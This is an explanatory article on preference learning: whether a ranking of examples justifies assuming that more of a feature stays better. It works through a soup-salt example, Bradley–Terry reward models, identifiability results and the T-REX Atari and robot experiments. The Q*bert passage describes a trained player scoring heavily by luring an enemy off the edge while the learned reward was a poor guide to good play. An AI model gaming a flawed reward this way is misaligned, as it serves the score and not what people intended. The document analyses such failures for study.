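# Does a ranking show that more is better? Extrapolating preferences beyond the ranked examples

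## What does a learner assume when it treats a ranking as a direction?

In preference learning, a machine learning system works out what people want from the choices they make between examples. It suits tasks where people can recognise a better result but cannot write a rule for producing one, and developers have used it on recommender systems, robots and most of the leading language models. The examples people rank cover only a limited range of what is possible. A system that tries to do better than all of them has to guess what people prefer outside that range, and a simple guess is that their preferences continue in the same direction.

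Suppose a cook tastes three soups containing 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 per cent salt, and likes the saltiest best and the blandest least. A computer program then has to make a better soup. It finds that the cook's favourite had more salt than the others, so it makes the next soup with 1.2 per cent. Whether the cook will like that soup depends on several things that the three tastings did not test.

The three soups are ranked examples, meaning items that someone has put in order or compared in pairs. Salt is a feature, a measurable property that varies in degree. The observed range is the span of feature values in the ranked examples, here 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. A preference is monotone in salt if it never falls as the salt rises, so that no amount is too much. The ranking is only relative, and all three soups may be poor. Similarly, Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*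 that the "chosen" answer in a pair of language model answers is better than the alternatives shown but may still be wrong.

### From a ranking to a score

Most learners turn rankings into numbers. A reward model is a function, r, that a learner fits to rankings and that gives every example a score. The usual way to fit one is the Bradley–Terry model of paired choice, in which the chance that a person prefers a to b depends only on the difference between their scores:

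P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If two soups have equal scores, the cook is equally likely to prefer either. Suppose the program awards five points for each per cent of salt, so that the three soups score 1, 2 and 3. The formula then gives a 73 per cent chance that the cook prefers the saltiest soup to the middle one, and an 88 per cent chance that the cook prefers it to the blandest. Fitting the model means choosing the r that makes people's observed choices most probable. Adding 100 to every score would change none of these probabilities, so a high score is not evidence that a soup is good in any absolute sense.

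The formula connects scores with choices but leaves open how the score depends on features such as salt. Whoever designed the program chose a straight line, five points per cent of salt, so the score keeps rising however salty the soup gets. The 1.2 per cent soup gets 6 points, which the formula converts into a 95 per cent chance that the cook will prefer it to the 0.6 per cent winner. For a 2 per cent soup, the chance is 99.9 per cent. The predicted probability therefore rises as the soup gets further from anything the cook has tasted. Reward models for language models are neural networks, and their predictions outside the data are harder to foresee than a straight line but no better grounded. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a network's course outside the data as "learned rather than observed".

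A reward model only scores options. The system that acts has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each thing it might do, such as each amount of salt or each possible answer to a prompt. During training, the policy repeatedly produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the standard form of this process, no person ranks the new answers. Lambert reports that the developers of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods were reused for ChatGPT, fitted the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then used it to train the policy on 31,000 prompts.

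Developers usually hold the policy back with a penalty. The quantity that training maximises is then

average of r(answer) − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

where β sets how heavily the penalty counts. KL divergence measures how far a trained model's behaviour has moved from that of the model it started as, by averaging, over the answers the trained model gives, the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows large when the trained model often gives answers that the starting model would hardly ever have given. The penalty limits how far the policy travels. It contains no information about whether the direction is right.

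Preference tuning trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the model's own probabilities. It raises the odds of the better answer over the worse one, relative to the odds in the starting model.

### The assumption and its four parts

The more-is-better assumption is that if a feature separated better examples from worse ones, more of it will keep adding value beyond the range of those examples. In the soup example, the better soups had more salt, up to 0.6 per cent, so the learner assumes that adding salt beyond 0.6 per cent will make the soup better still.

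That is really four assumptions in one. Write the value of an example as V(f, o, c), where f is the amount of the feature the person cared about, o stands for everything else the person values, and c is the situation. The program needs all of the following to be true:

- The feature it has picked out is f, and not something that happened to accompany f.
- V keeps rising in f beyond the observed range.
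- The other valued things, o, stay as they were while f goes up.
- The situation, c, is the one in which the person did the ranking.

Researchers have sometimes relied on this assumption openly. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained game-playing agents and simulated robots on ranked demonstrations, and looked for features that correlate with rank "in a manner that can be extrapolated beyond the demonstrations".

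Each part can fail while the other three hold, and real tasters supply most of the evidence needed to see how. Hayabuchi, Morita and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of preferred salt concentration in soup*, asked 584 people across Japan to taste six salt solutions, half of them with added monosodium glutamate (MSG), which gives the savoury taste called umami. Neither the tasters nor the staff knew which cup was which. The tasters marked the palatability of each on a 100-millimetre line, and the average marks were these:

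| Salt | Without MSG | With MSG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30.7 | 60.6 |
| 0.6% | 44.8 | 57.4 |
| 0.9% | 40.7 | 51.6 |

The base was distilled water, so these were only loosely soups, and 88 per cent of the tasters were women. Ajinomoto, a company that sells MSG, supplied the MSG and appears among the authors' affiliations, which is a reason for some caution about the right-hand column.

The left-hand column shows satiation, the point beyond which more of a good thing adds nothing or makes matters worse. A program that saw only the two weaker solutions would correctly learn that people like the saltier one, but if it kept adding salt up to 0.9 per cent, it would make a worse drink. The turning point also varies between foods. *Effects of Salt and Fat Combinations on Taste Preference and Perception* tested a food with 0.04 to 2 per cent salt and found it most pleasant at around 0.25 to 0.5 per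 cent. Some features may have no turning point within the range that people encounter. In *Relationships between Intensity and Liking for Chemosensory Stimuli in Food Models*, liking rose with perceived sweetness but followed an inverted U for perceived saltiness, so a program that assumed more is better would have been right about sugar and wrong about salt. The result for sugar also depends on the food, since the same study cites earlier work on sweetened milk in which liking peaked at 10 per cent sucrose.

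Crediting the wrong feature is a different mistake. If the tasters had compared only the 0.3 per cent salt solution without MSG and the 0.9 per cent solution with it, the saltier one would have won, 51.6 to 30.7, and a program that records salt but not MSG would have credited the salt. Yet among the solutions with MSG, each addition of salt lowered the score, and the least salty was the best liked of all six. Tasting saltier doesn't explain the preference either, because the 0.3 per cent solution with MSG tasted less salty than the 0.6 per cent solution without it (39.1 against 55.8 on a similar line), and people liked it much more. Adding more of what the tasters did care about might have kept improving the drink, but the program would have added salt instead.

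The same difficulty arises with language models, where the features are harder to separate than salt and MSG. Zhao imagines a rater who prefers a cautious medical answer that is open about uncertainty to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That choice does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers they would pick.

A tradeoff arises when getting more of one valued quality requires giving up some of another. A diner might enjoy soup more with every increase in salt, never reaching satiation, but also want healthy blood pressure. Hayabuchi and colleagues review the evidence that higher sodium intake is associated with higher blood pressure. A 250-millilitre bowl of soup contains 1.5 grams of salt at 0.6 per cent and 5 grams at 2 per cent. The World Health Organization recommends that adults eat less than 5 grams in a whole day. The program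 was right that the diner would prefer the taste of the saltier soup, but the diner still should not want it. The tradeoff can sometimes be avoided, as when the 0.3 per cent solution with MSG outscored the 0.9 per cent solution with MSG while containing 60 per cent less sodium.

Preferences are context-dependent when they change with the situation, the task or the other options. The review *Effect of Physical Exercise on Taste Perceptions* found that people's preference for salty tastes increases during and after exercise. If the cook did the tasting straight after a long run, the ranking may have been accurate for that hour. The cook might have wanted more salt then, and the same soup could disappoint at a desk the next day. Preferences can also change more slowly. Hayabuchi and colleagues cite work in which the preferred level of salt followed people's habitual diet and fell after several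 months of eating less salt.

The cook's rejection of the 1.2 per cent soup does not by itself show which part of the assumption failed. If the cause was satiation, the program should go back towards 0.6 per cent. If the program had the wrong feature, it should stop adjusting the salt and find out what else distinguished the winning soup.

### Two claims that resemble it

The sentence "more of what people value is better" is true by definition if "what people value" means utility, the quantity that is higher whenever a person gets something they prefer. It is easy to mistake for a defence of the more-is-better assumption, but it doesn't show whether more of a particular feature, such as salt, is better. A cook who likes soup best at 0.7 per cent salt gets more utility by leaving the salt at that level than by adding more.

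Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so any score that always rises with the true reward will do for optimisation. That seems right, but the more-is-better assumption is a different claim, that the true reward itself rises with some feature of the answers. The two are easy to confuse when a measured quantity is named after what it stands in for, as when engineers call a learned score "helpfulness".

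The other claim, about algorithms, is that a learner's score for a should go up, or at least not go down, when someone tells it that a beats b. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) calls a learning method monotone when it has this property. Unfortunately, the same word is used for the more-is-better assumption, though neither the property nor the assumption implies the other.

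Their smallest example can be restated with soup. Suppose a soup's score is a weight times the amount of salt, and the user prefers a soup with one unit of salt to a soup with two. The learner responds by lowering the weight. This also lowers the score of the preferred soup, because it contains salt too. A soup with no salt keeps its score, so it rises relative to the preferred soup even though nobody compared it with anything. The learner extrapolates in a straight line without limit, so it applies the preference for less salt beyond the two soups that were compared.

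By contrast, the simplest Bradley–Terry learner keeps a separate score for each soup and ignores salt. An earlier proof shows that adding a win for a soup never lowers that soup's score. The learner also assumes nothing about soups outside the ranking, which makes it useless for judging them. Fageot and colleagues note that an example that never appears in the comparisons gets a score of zero. Practical systems need to generalise, and when they do, they can lose the guarantee that a win never lowers the winner's score. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) reports this in language models.

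### The simplest rival to a monotone preference

An ideal point is the level or combination of features that a person likes best, with liking falling as the distance from it grows. The simplest version is

liking = −(distance from ideal)²

With several features, the distance is the ordinary geometric one, so a soup can miss the ideal by being too salty, too thin, or a little of both. Massimino and Davenport (2018) use a model of this kind in *As you like it* to locate a person's ideal from paired comparisons. They cite evidence that it describes people's behaviour more accurately than the low-rank models used in matrix completion, a standard way of predicting a person's missing ratings. Lambert introduces rewards with a similar example, in which a thermostat earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. Heating can therefore raise the reward when the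 room is cold but lower it once the room is warm enough.

Give the cook an ideal of 0.7 per cent salt, just above the saltiest soup on the table, and set the liking beside the program's straight-line score:

| Salt | Straight-line score | Liking, with an ideal of 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 | −0.25 |
| 0.4% | 2 | −0.09 |
| 0.6% | 3 | −0.01 |
| 0.9% | 4.5 | −0.04 |
| 1.2% | 6 | −0.25 |

Both columns match the cook's ranking of the three soups. At 1.2 per cent, the straight line reaches its highest score so far, but the cook likes that soup only as much as the blandest of the original three.

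## What can a ranking say about cases outside the ranked range?

Take 0.2 per cent of salt as one unit, so that the cook's three soups are at levels 1, 2 and 3, and a soup with 1 per cent salt is at level 5. Suppose two cooks taste the three soups. Each cook's utility, u, depends on the salt level, x, in a different way:

Cook A: u = x

Cook B: u = −(x − 3.5)² / 4

Cook A's utility is the soup program's straight-line score. As in the earlier example, cook B's ideal point is 0.7 per cent salt, which is now level 3.5.

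| Level | Cook A | Cook B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.56 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.56 |

Both cooks rank salt level 3 over level 2 over level 1, but they differ on level 5. Cook A gets 2 more units of utility from level 5 than from level 3, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 0.88 chance that A chooses level 5 over level 3. Cook B gets half a unit less from level 5, so the chance is 0.38. The ranking alone doesn't give a program enough information to distinguish the two cooks, and getting the same ranking again from the same three soups wouldn't help.

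Any other curve that puts the utilities of the three soups in the same order also fits the ranking, whatever utility it gives a fourth soup. A learner's prediction for level 5 therefore comes from its assumptions about the shape of the curve.

### What choice frequencies add

People are not perfectly consistent, so how often they choose one soup over another carries more information than the ranking does. Cook A gains one unit at each step, so A chooses the saltier soup 73 per cent of the time in both neighbouring pairs. Cook B gains one unit from level 1 to level 2 but only half a unit from level 2 to level 3, so B chooses the saltier soup 73 per cent of the time in the first pair and 62 per cent in the second. A learner can detect that B's preference for more salt is weakening without anyone tasting a soup above level 3.

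Detecting a difference of this size takes roughly 285 tasting judgments of each pair, for one cook and one feature. This assumes a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference and catches a real difference of this size four times in five.

The learner can do this only because the cooks sometimes choose the worse soup. If cook B always chose the better one, the learner would get only the order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that comparisons without errors reveal only the order of the options, while errors that follow the Bradley–Terry pattern also reveal the sizes of the differences. The paper adds that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on having unlimited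 data.

Even unlimited data would not separate a peak from a plateau. Suppose the learner knows for certain that the two steps are worth 1 and 0.5. Here are four ways the utility could continue:

| Above level 3, the utility | Chance of choosing level 5 over level 3 |
|---|---|
| peaks at 3.5 and then falls (cook B) | 38% |
| follows cook B's to 3.5 and then stays flat | 52% |
| keeps rising, each step worth half the last | 59% |
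| keeps rising by 0.5 a level | 73% |

All four produce the same frequencies for every pair among levels 1, 2 and 3. The fading is good evidence against cook A's curve, but it doesn't show that extra salt will do harm, or even that it will stop helping. If the learner assumes a parabola, the two steps put the peak at exactly 3.5. That would look like a discovery, but it would come mostly from the assumption.

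### The link between liking and choosing

The gains may only appear to fade. To infer utilities from choice frequencies, a learner needs a link, the rule that turns a difference in utility into a probability of choice. The Bradley–Terry model applies the same S-shaped curve to every pair. Suppose instead that cook A's palate dulls as soups get saltier, so that comparing levels 2 and 3 is twice as noisy as comparing levels 1 and 2. A still gains a full unit of utility at each step, but the second step affects A's choices as half a unit would, so A chooses level 3 over level 2 only 62 per cent of the time. A's choice frequencies then match cook B's, even though A would be happier with level 5.

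In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) state that it is impossible to infer preferences from noisy choices without assumptions about the noise. They propose recording how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. They give a condition on response times under which choices reveal preferences whatever the noise looks like. If the noise is symmetric, they can also work out preferences for pairs that nobody compared. This doesn't help with level 5, because a soup that appears in no pair has no response times.

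A learner can also try to estimate the link. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the link, requiring only that the link never falls as the difference in scores grows. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) trains language models without assuming a known link, and warns that a wrong one can bias the inferred rewards. His approach works because the step from level 1 to level 3 must equal the sum of the two smaller steps. With enough overlapping comparisons, only one set of scores fits, apart from its scale and starting point. Both methods assume that one link serves all pairs, so neither would account for the dulled palate. Kallus also requires the compared pairs to cover the answers that the starting model can give.

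Suppose the learner has the right link and knows every choice probability exactly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a result by Skalse and colleagues that, in this best case, the probabilities determine the total reward of every possible course of behaviour, up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. But the result requires comparisons among all possible courses of behaviour, so no case lies outside the observed range. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the learner later encounters very different states, the learned reward "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm", meaning the algorithm's built-in tendency to prefer some explanations of the data to others.

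### Why a distant ideal point looks like a direction

Perhaps the learner can at least assume that everyone has an ideal point. The psychologist Clyde Coombs built his unfolding model on this idea, placing the items and each person's ideal point on a single line. *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements* describes how the midpoints between items divide the line into regions, each with its own ranking. For soups with salt levels 1, 2 and 3, the midpoints are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. A cook who ranks them 3, 2, 1 has an ideal point above 2.5. It could be 2.6, in which case the top soup already has too much salt, or it could be far above 3.

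Choice frequencies narrow this down only when the ideal is close. If the curve is of the same kind and scaled so that the first pair still gives 73 per cent, telling the cook apart from cook A takes about 5,600 judgments of each pair when the ideal is at level 10, and about 770,000 when it is at level 100.

The geometry is easier to see with two features, such as salt and thickness. The cook likes all the soups on a circle around the ideal point equally, because they are equally far from the ideal. If the ideal is near the examples, the circle bends noticeably as it passes among them. If the ideal is very far away, the circle is so large that the part near the examples is almost straight. Circles of slightly different sizes then look like parallel lines, and getting closer to the ideal means moving straight across them.

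The algebra gives the same picture. Let y be a soup's position, and put the ideal at distance R in direction d. The squared distance between them is

R² − 2R(d · y) + |y|²

The first term is the same for every soup. The second measures how far the soup lies in direction d and is multiplied by R, so when R is large enough it far outweighs the third term, which produces the curvature. The formula then reduces to a rule that more in direction d is better.

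Van Deun, Groenen and Delbeke (2005), in *VIPSCAL*, warn against relying on this limit in practice. They fitted a model that allowed both ideal points and straight directions to 39 staff members' rankings of ten psychology journals, expecting directions to replace the distant ideal points. Some distant ideal points remained because they gave a different order from the corresponding direction. To illustrate with soups, if the ideal is 100 units away, a soup 1 unit towards it is 99 units from the ideal, while a soup 1.1 units towards it but 5 units to the side is 99.03 units from it. The second soup is further in the right direction, but the first is closer to the ideal.

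When examples differ in several features, a ranking can contain some information about a peak far from them, but the peak is still hard to locate. Massimino and Davenport describe each comparison as showing which side of a flat boundary the peak, or ideal point, is on. If the items are too close together, nearly all the boundaries pass near the centre of the group, and even the peak's distance from that centre can't be estimated accurately.

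### When is a learner sure to beat its demonstrator?

Some researchers have asked what would guarantee success outside the observed range. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, consider a learner that watches a demonstrator perform a task, infers a reward for each state the task can be in, and trains a policy to collect as much of that reward as possible. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The learner is certain to beat the demonstrator if

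J(best) − J(demonstrations) > feature gap + 2 × largest reward error / (1 − γ)

- J(best) is the true reward that the best possible policy would collect over the whole task, and J(demonstrations) is the average that the demonstrations collected. The left-hand side is therefore the room for improvement.
- The feature gap compares the best policy with the learned one. Add up how much of each feature each policy encounters, and take the largest difference for any feature.
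- The largest reward error is the greatest amount by which the learned reward is wrong in any state.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes each step count slightly less than the one before. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up an error that recurs at every step.

The proof compares how far the learned policy and the demonstrations each fall short of the best policy. The learned policy can fall short because it encounters different amounts of the features or because the learned reward is wrong. The right-hand side is the largest shortfall these two causes can produce together. If the demonstrations fall short by more than that, the learned policy must perform better than the demonstrations.

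With γ at 0.99, the last term is 200 times the largest error. Suppose the demonstrations fall 5 points short of the best policy. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the last term is 2, and the guarantee holds as long as the feature gap is below 3. An error of 0.03 in even one state raises the term to 6, and the guarantee no longer holds. The learner might still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

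The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is bad, and it concerns the average demonstration. If the demonstrations range from poor to good, a learner can beat their average by copying the best of them, without extrapolating. Brown and colleagues separately define what it means to beat the best demonstration, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

The largest reward error is the harder problem because it covers every state, including those that no demonstration visited. Suppose the program has learned cook A's straight line but is working for cook B. We can shift one curve to match the other at levels 1 and 2, since adding a constant changes no choices. The error is then 0.5 at level 3, 3 at level 5 and 18 at level 10. Ranked examples from levels 1 to 3 can keep the error small at those levels, but the condition requires it to be small everywhere.

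Better training can't make up for a wrong reward. Brown and colleagues point out that if the learner knew the reward exactly, ordinary reinforcement learning could keep the feature gap small. With a wrong reward, more training can widen the gap by moving the policy further from the one that is actually best. The theorem shows that a reward that is nearly right everywhere leads to good performance, but the original problem remains of learning such a reward from examples that cover only part of the range.

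### How comparisons rule out rewards

Rankings help a learner narrow down what people want. Brown and colleagues prove that a full ranking of policies rules out at least as many candidate rewards as knowing only the best policy, and can rule out more. Someone who watches only the best route to work learns that the other routes are worse, but not that one is slightly slower and another is impassable.

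Their halving result concerns how fast the candidates disappear. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each comparison then requires the winner's weighted total to be higher than the loser's, which puts the true weights on one side of a flat boundary and rules out everything on the other side. If the boundaries fall at random, each comparison removes about half of the wrong candidates that remain:

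wrong candidates left after k comparisons = starting number / 2ᵏ

Seven comparisons remove more than 99 per cent of them, and ten remove 99.9 per cent. "At random" means that every correct comparison among all possible courses of behaviour is equally likely to be drawn. Brown and colleagues call this infeasible in practice, so they generate ranked examples by adding noise to a copied policy.

Comparisons drawn from a narrow range can rule out far fewer than half of the remaining possibilities. If salt is the only feature, the first comparison shows that its weight is positive, and the other two add nothing.

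Assuming that reward is linear in known features also means assuming that the list of features is complete and that each extra unit of a feature is worth exactly as much as the last. For any feature with a positive weight, the second assumption means that more is always better. A learner that starts from these assumptions could not infer cook B's preferences from any number of comparisons, because they were never among the candidates it considered.

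The designer can include cook B again by adding salt squared as a second feature. B's utility is then 1.75 times the salt, minus 0.25 times the salt squared, minus a constant, which is linear in the two features. With this feature added, the comparisons rule out much less. If all directions in the plane of the two weights start out equally likely, the first comparison removes half of them and the other two remove only another 2 per cent. That leaves 48 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent if each comparison had halved what remained. The remaining utility curves include ones that peak at any level above 2.5 and ones that never peak.

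Brown and colleagues note that the features can be as complex as the internal activations of a neural network. This makes it much easier to accept that the reward is linear in the features, since almost any reward is linear in some set of features. But it is then harder to accept that the features are known, because the network learned them from data too.

### What a fitted reward model recovers

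In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyze comparisons without assuming that people have true scores in their heads. They show that with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training recovers the real choice probabilities if some set of scores can reproduce them, and otherwise finds the closest probabilities that scores can produce. In both cases, training weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so a pair that never appears has no weight.

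With limited data, accuracy depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the difference between the true scores of two answers, and pairs with larger margins are easier to rank correctly. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the scores of the answers on which the model will be tested. It is the smallest possible ratio of how much two candidate scoring functions disagree on the compared pairs to how much they disagree on the test answers. The guarantee weakens as connectivity shrinks.

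In the soup example, Cook B and the cook whose liking levels off at 3.5 agree on levels 1 to 3 but disagree about level 5. If both are among the candidates and the test includes level 5, connectivity is zero and the guarantee is empty. If the designer allows only straight-line candidates, connectivity rises above zero and the guarantee is no longer empty, but it holds only for a cook whose liking really is a straight line.

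Pukdee and colleagues also measured these quantities on real data. They trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset, using the internal representations of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on answers from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
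|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets concentrate on safety, and the models trained on them did worst despite their large margins. Connectivity seems to explain part of that, though there were only four datasets, and the one with the lowest connectivity did not produce the lowest accuracy. Another reward model supplied the "correct" answers, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than directly with people. The experiment tested a change of subject matter but not answers that training had pushed to extremes.

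The choice of pairs matters within a single subject too. Zhao observes that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, a model may learn about format and when to refuse from the data, but not about subtle truthfulness.

### Why purchases do not reveal a peak

Economists have studied a similar limit using records of what shoppers buy at different prices. They ask whether any utility function could explain the purchases. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) points out that a constant utility function would fit all possible data, because a shopper who didn't care about anything might buy anything. Economists usually exclude this trivial answer by assuming non-satiation, which means that for any basket of goods, some slightly different basket would be better.

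In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets fits any non-satiated utility function, it also fits one that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave. Strictly increasing means that more is always better, and concave means that extra units of a good never become more valuable as the shopper gets more of it. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes the weaker and stronger assumptions as having the same empirical content, which means that no finite set of such purchases can support one against the other.

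The proof builds the increasing utility directly:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases k, of Uₖ + λₖ pₖ · (x − xₖ)

Here xₖ is the basket the shopper bought at prices pₖ, and Uₖ and λₖ are numbers, with λₖ positive, chosen so that each purchase is the best one available at the time. Each purchase contributes a flat surface that rises with every good, because prices are positive. As *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains, the utility of any basket is the height of the lowest surface there, so utility also rises with every good.

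Cook B's shopping shows what this construction leaves out. Suppose B values salt as before and also values each unit of money left over at one unit of utility. B has a favourite amount of salt, 3.5 units, but always wants more money and so is never satiated overall. B buys one unit of salt at a price of 1.25, two at 0.75 and three at 0.25, and buys less than 3.5 units at any price above zero. The same three purchases would also fit a shopper whose liking for salt matches B's up to level 3 and then rises by 0.1 with every further level. The purchases don't reveal B's dislike of very salty soup, because B has no reason to pay for too much salt.

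Collecting more purchases doesn't solve the problem. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) reviews the case of infinitely many purchases. Some infinite sets of purchases fit no concave utility function, but the economist Philip Reny proved in 2015 that consistent purchases still fit a utility function that never falls as the amounts increase.

Paired tastings can reveal preferences that don't show up in purchases, because the cook pays for neither soup. If cook B repeatedly chooses level 3 over level 5, the learner has direct evidence that more salt can be worse. The learner can get this evidence only if someone makes a soup at level 5 and includes it in the comparison.

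## When have robots and game players outdone their ranked examples?

A learner can extrapolate correctly beyond its ranked examples, even though the ranking can't prove the extrapolation is right. Since 2019, researchers have trained game players and simulated robots on rankings of poor performances, and some of these learners have scored several times as much as the best performance in the ranking.

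Earlier methods mostly kept the learner near its demonstrator's level. Some copied the demonstrator's actions. Others used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, but they usually looked for a reward that made the demonstrations seem close to perfect. If the demonstrator played badly, the learner aimed for bad play too. Syed and Schapire proved in 2008 that a learner can be sure of beating its demonstrator if it knows beforehand which features are good and which are bad, but someone had to write the features by hand and label them. A ranking offers a way to learn from examples which features are good.

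### How T-REX learns from bad games

Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*. A trajectory is a recording of one attempt at a task. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded twelve attempts by an AI player at different points in its training and ranked them by the real game score.

A program picks two recordings at random, cuts a clip of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked recording as the better one. Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, but cutting them into clips produced 6,000 pairs for most games. Some labels are wrong, because a good game can contain a bad stretch.

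A neural network then learns to give each observation a reward. The rewards in a clip add up to the clip's score, and training adjusts the network until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the two clips' scores, predicts the labels well. The network's only input is the screen, with the game score and remaining lives blanked out so that it can't simply read them. Finally, an algorithm trains a new player for 50 million frames to collect as much of the learned reward as possible, without using any further rankings.

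The network could in principle learn a reward that peaks and then falls, but two design choices favour more over less. First, when clips are cut from two recordings, the clip from the better recording must start no earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the better recording's clip will therefore usually show fewer bricks, and the network learns that missing bricks are good. Brown and colleagues found that this rule worked better than cutting clips at random, probably in part because it encourages rewards that are "monotonically increasing as progress is made in the game". Second, every reward is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 before the player receives it, so surviving for another frame always adds to the total reward.

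The table gives the real game scores. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which paid online workers ranked the same recordings by watching them in pairs.

| Game | Best ranked example | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
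| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best example in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These figures somewhat overstate T-REX's typical performance, because each comes from the best of three training runs. The examples also came from a player that was training on the real score, so whatever improved from one example to the next was probably something the score rewarded.

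Brown and colleagues tested whether the learned reward itself extrapolated by applying it to recordings of much better play that the network had never seen. Its predictions followed the real scores closely in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no player in the ranked examples had achieved. The network had learned from partial successes that fewer aliens were better, which was still true when none were left.

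### Hero, Pong and Q\*bert

In the other three games, the learned reward matched the real score less closely. The worst result was in Hero, where the player moves through a maze, blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. T-REX scored zero, although the best example had scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues attributed this to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game.

In Pong, T-REX scored four points higher than the best of its twelve examples but still lost. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21. All twelve examples were defeats, and the learned reward favoured long, close games. A weak player who loses narrowly has probably held out for longer than one who loses 21–0, so among the examples a longer game would have been a sign of better play. This doesn't hold for a player good enough to win, because the best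 possible result is a quick 21–0 victory.

The largest gain was in Q\*bert, but it is the weakest evidence for extrapolation. In the game, a snake called Coily chases the player around a pyramid of cubes. The trained player found a repeatable way to score points by getting Coily to jump off the edge, which never happened in the examples. It scored 40 times as much as the best example, even though the learned reward was a poor guide to good play. A high score therefore doesn't show that the learner inferred what people wanted.

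For the human rankings, six workers voted on each pair of examples, and the researchers dropped pairs with a tie or a "Not Sure" majority. The remaining votes agreed with the real scores on 63 to 88 per cent of pairs in seven games and on 59 per cent in Enduro. T-REX still beat the best example in five of the eight games. Accuracy alone doesn't explain where T-REX succeeded, since it did so in Beam Rider with 63 per cent agreement and failed in Pong with 80 per cent.

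Brown and colleagues also replaced the AI player's recordings with human novices' games, ranked by real score. T-REX easily beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman, scoring 551 against 1,360, and in Montezuma's Revenge, scoring 0 against 2,600. Like Hero, these two games involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives.

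### Running robots

The researchers used the same method to train three simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible without falling. They gave each robot only the worst of the ranked recordings at first, then added better ones in stages. The table shows distance travelled. The last column shows the distance after training directly on the true reward, which gives a rough ceiling.

| Robot and stage | Best ranked example | T-REX | Trained on the true reward |
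|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

In the worst HalfCheetah recordings, the robot crawls. T-REX trained a robot that crawled in much the same way, only faster. This robot continued the trend in the ranking but didn't find the better gait. The robots reached 143 only after the ranked examples included better movement.

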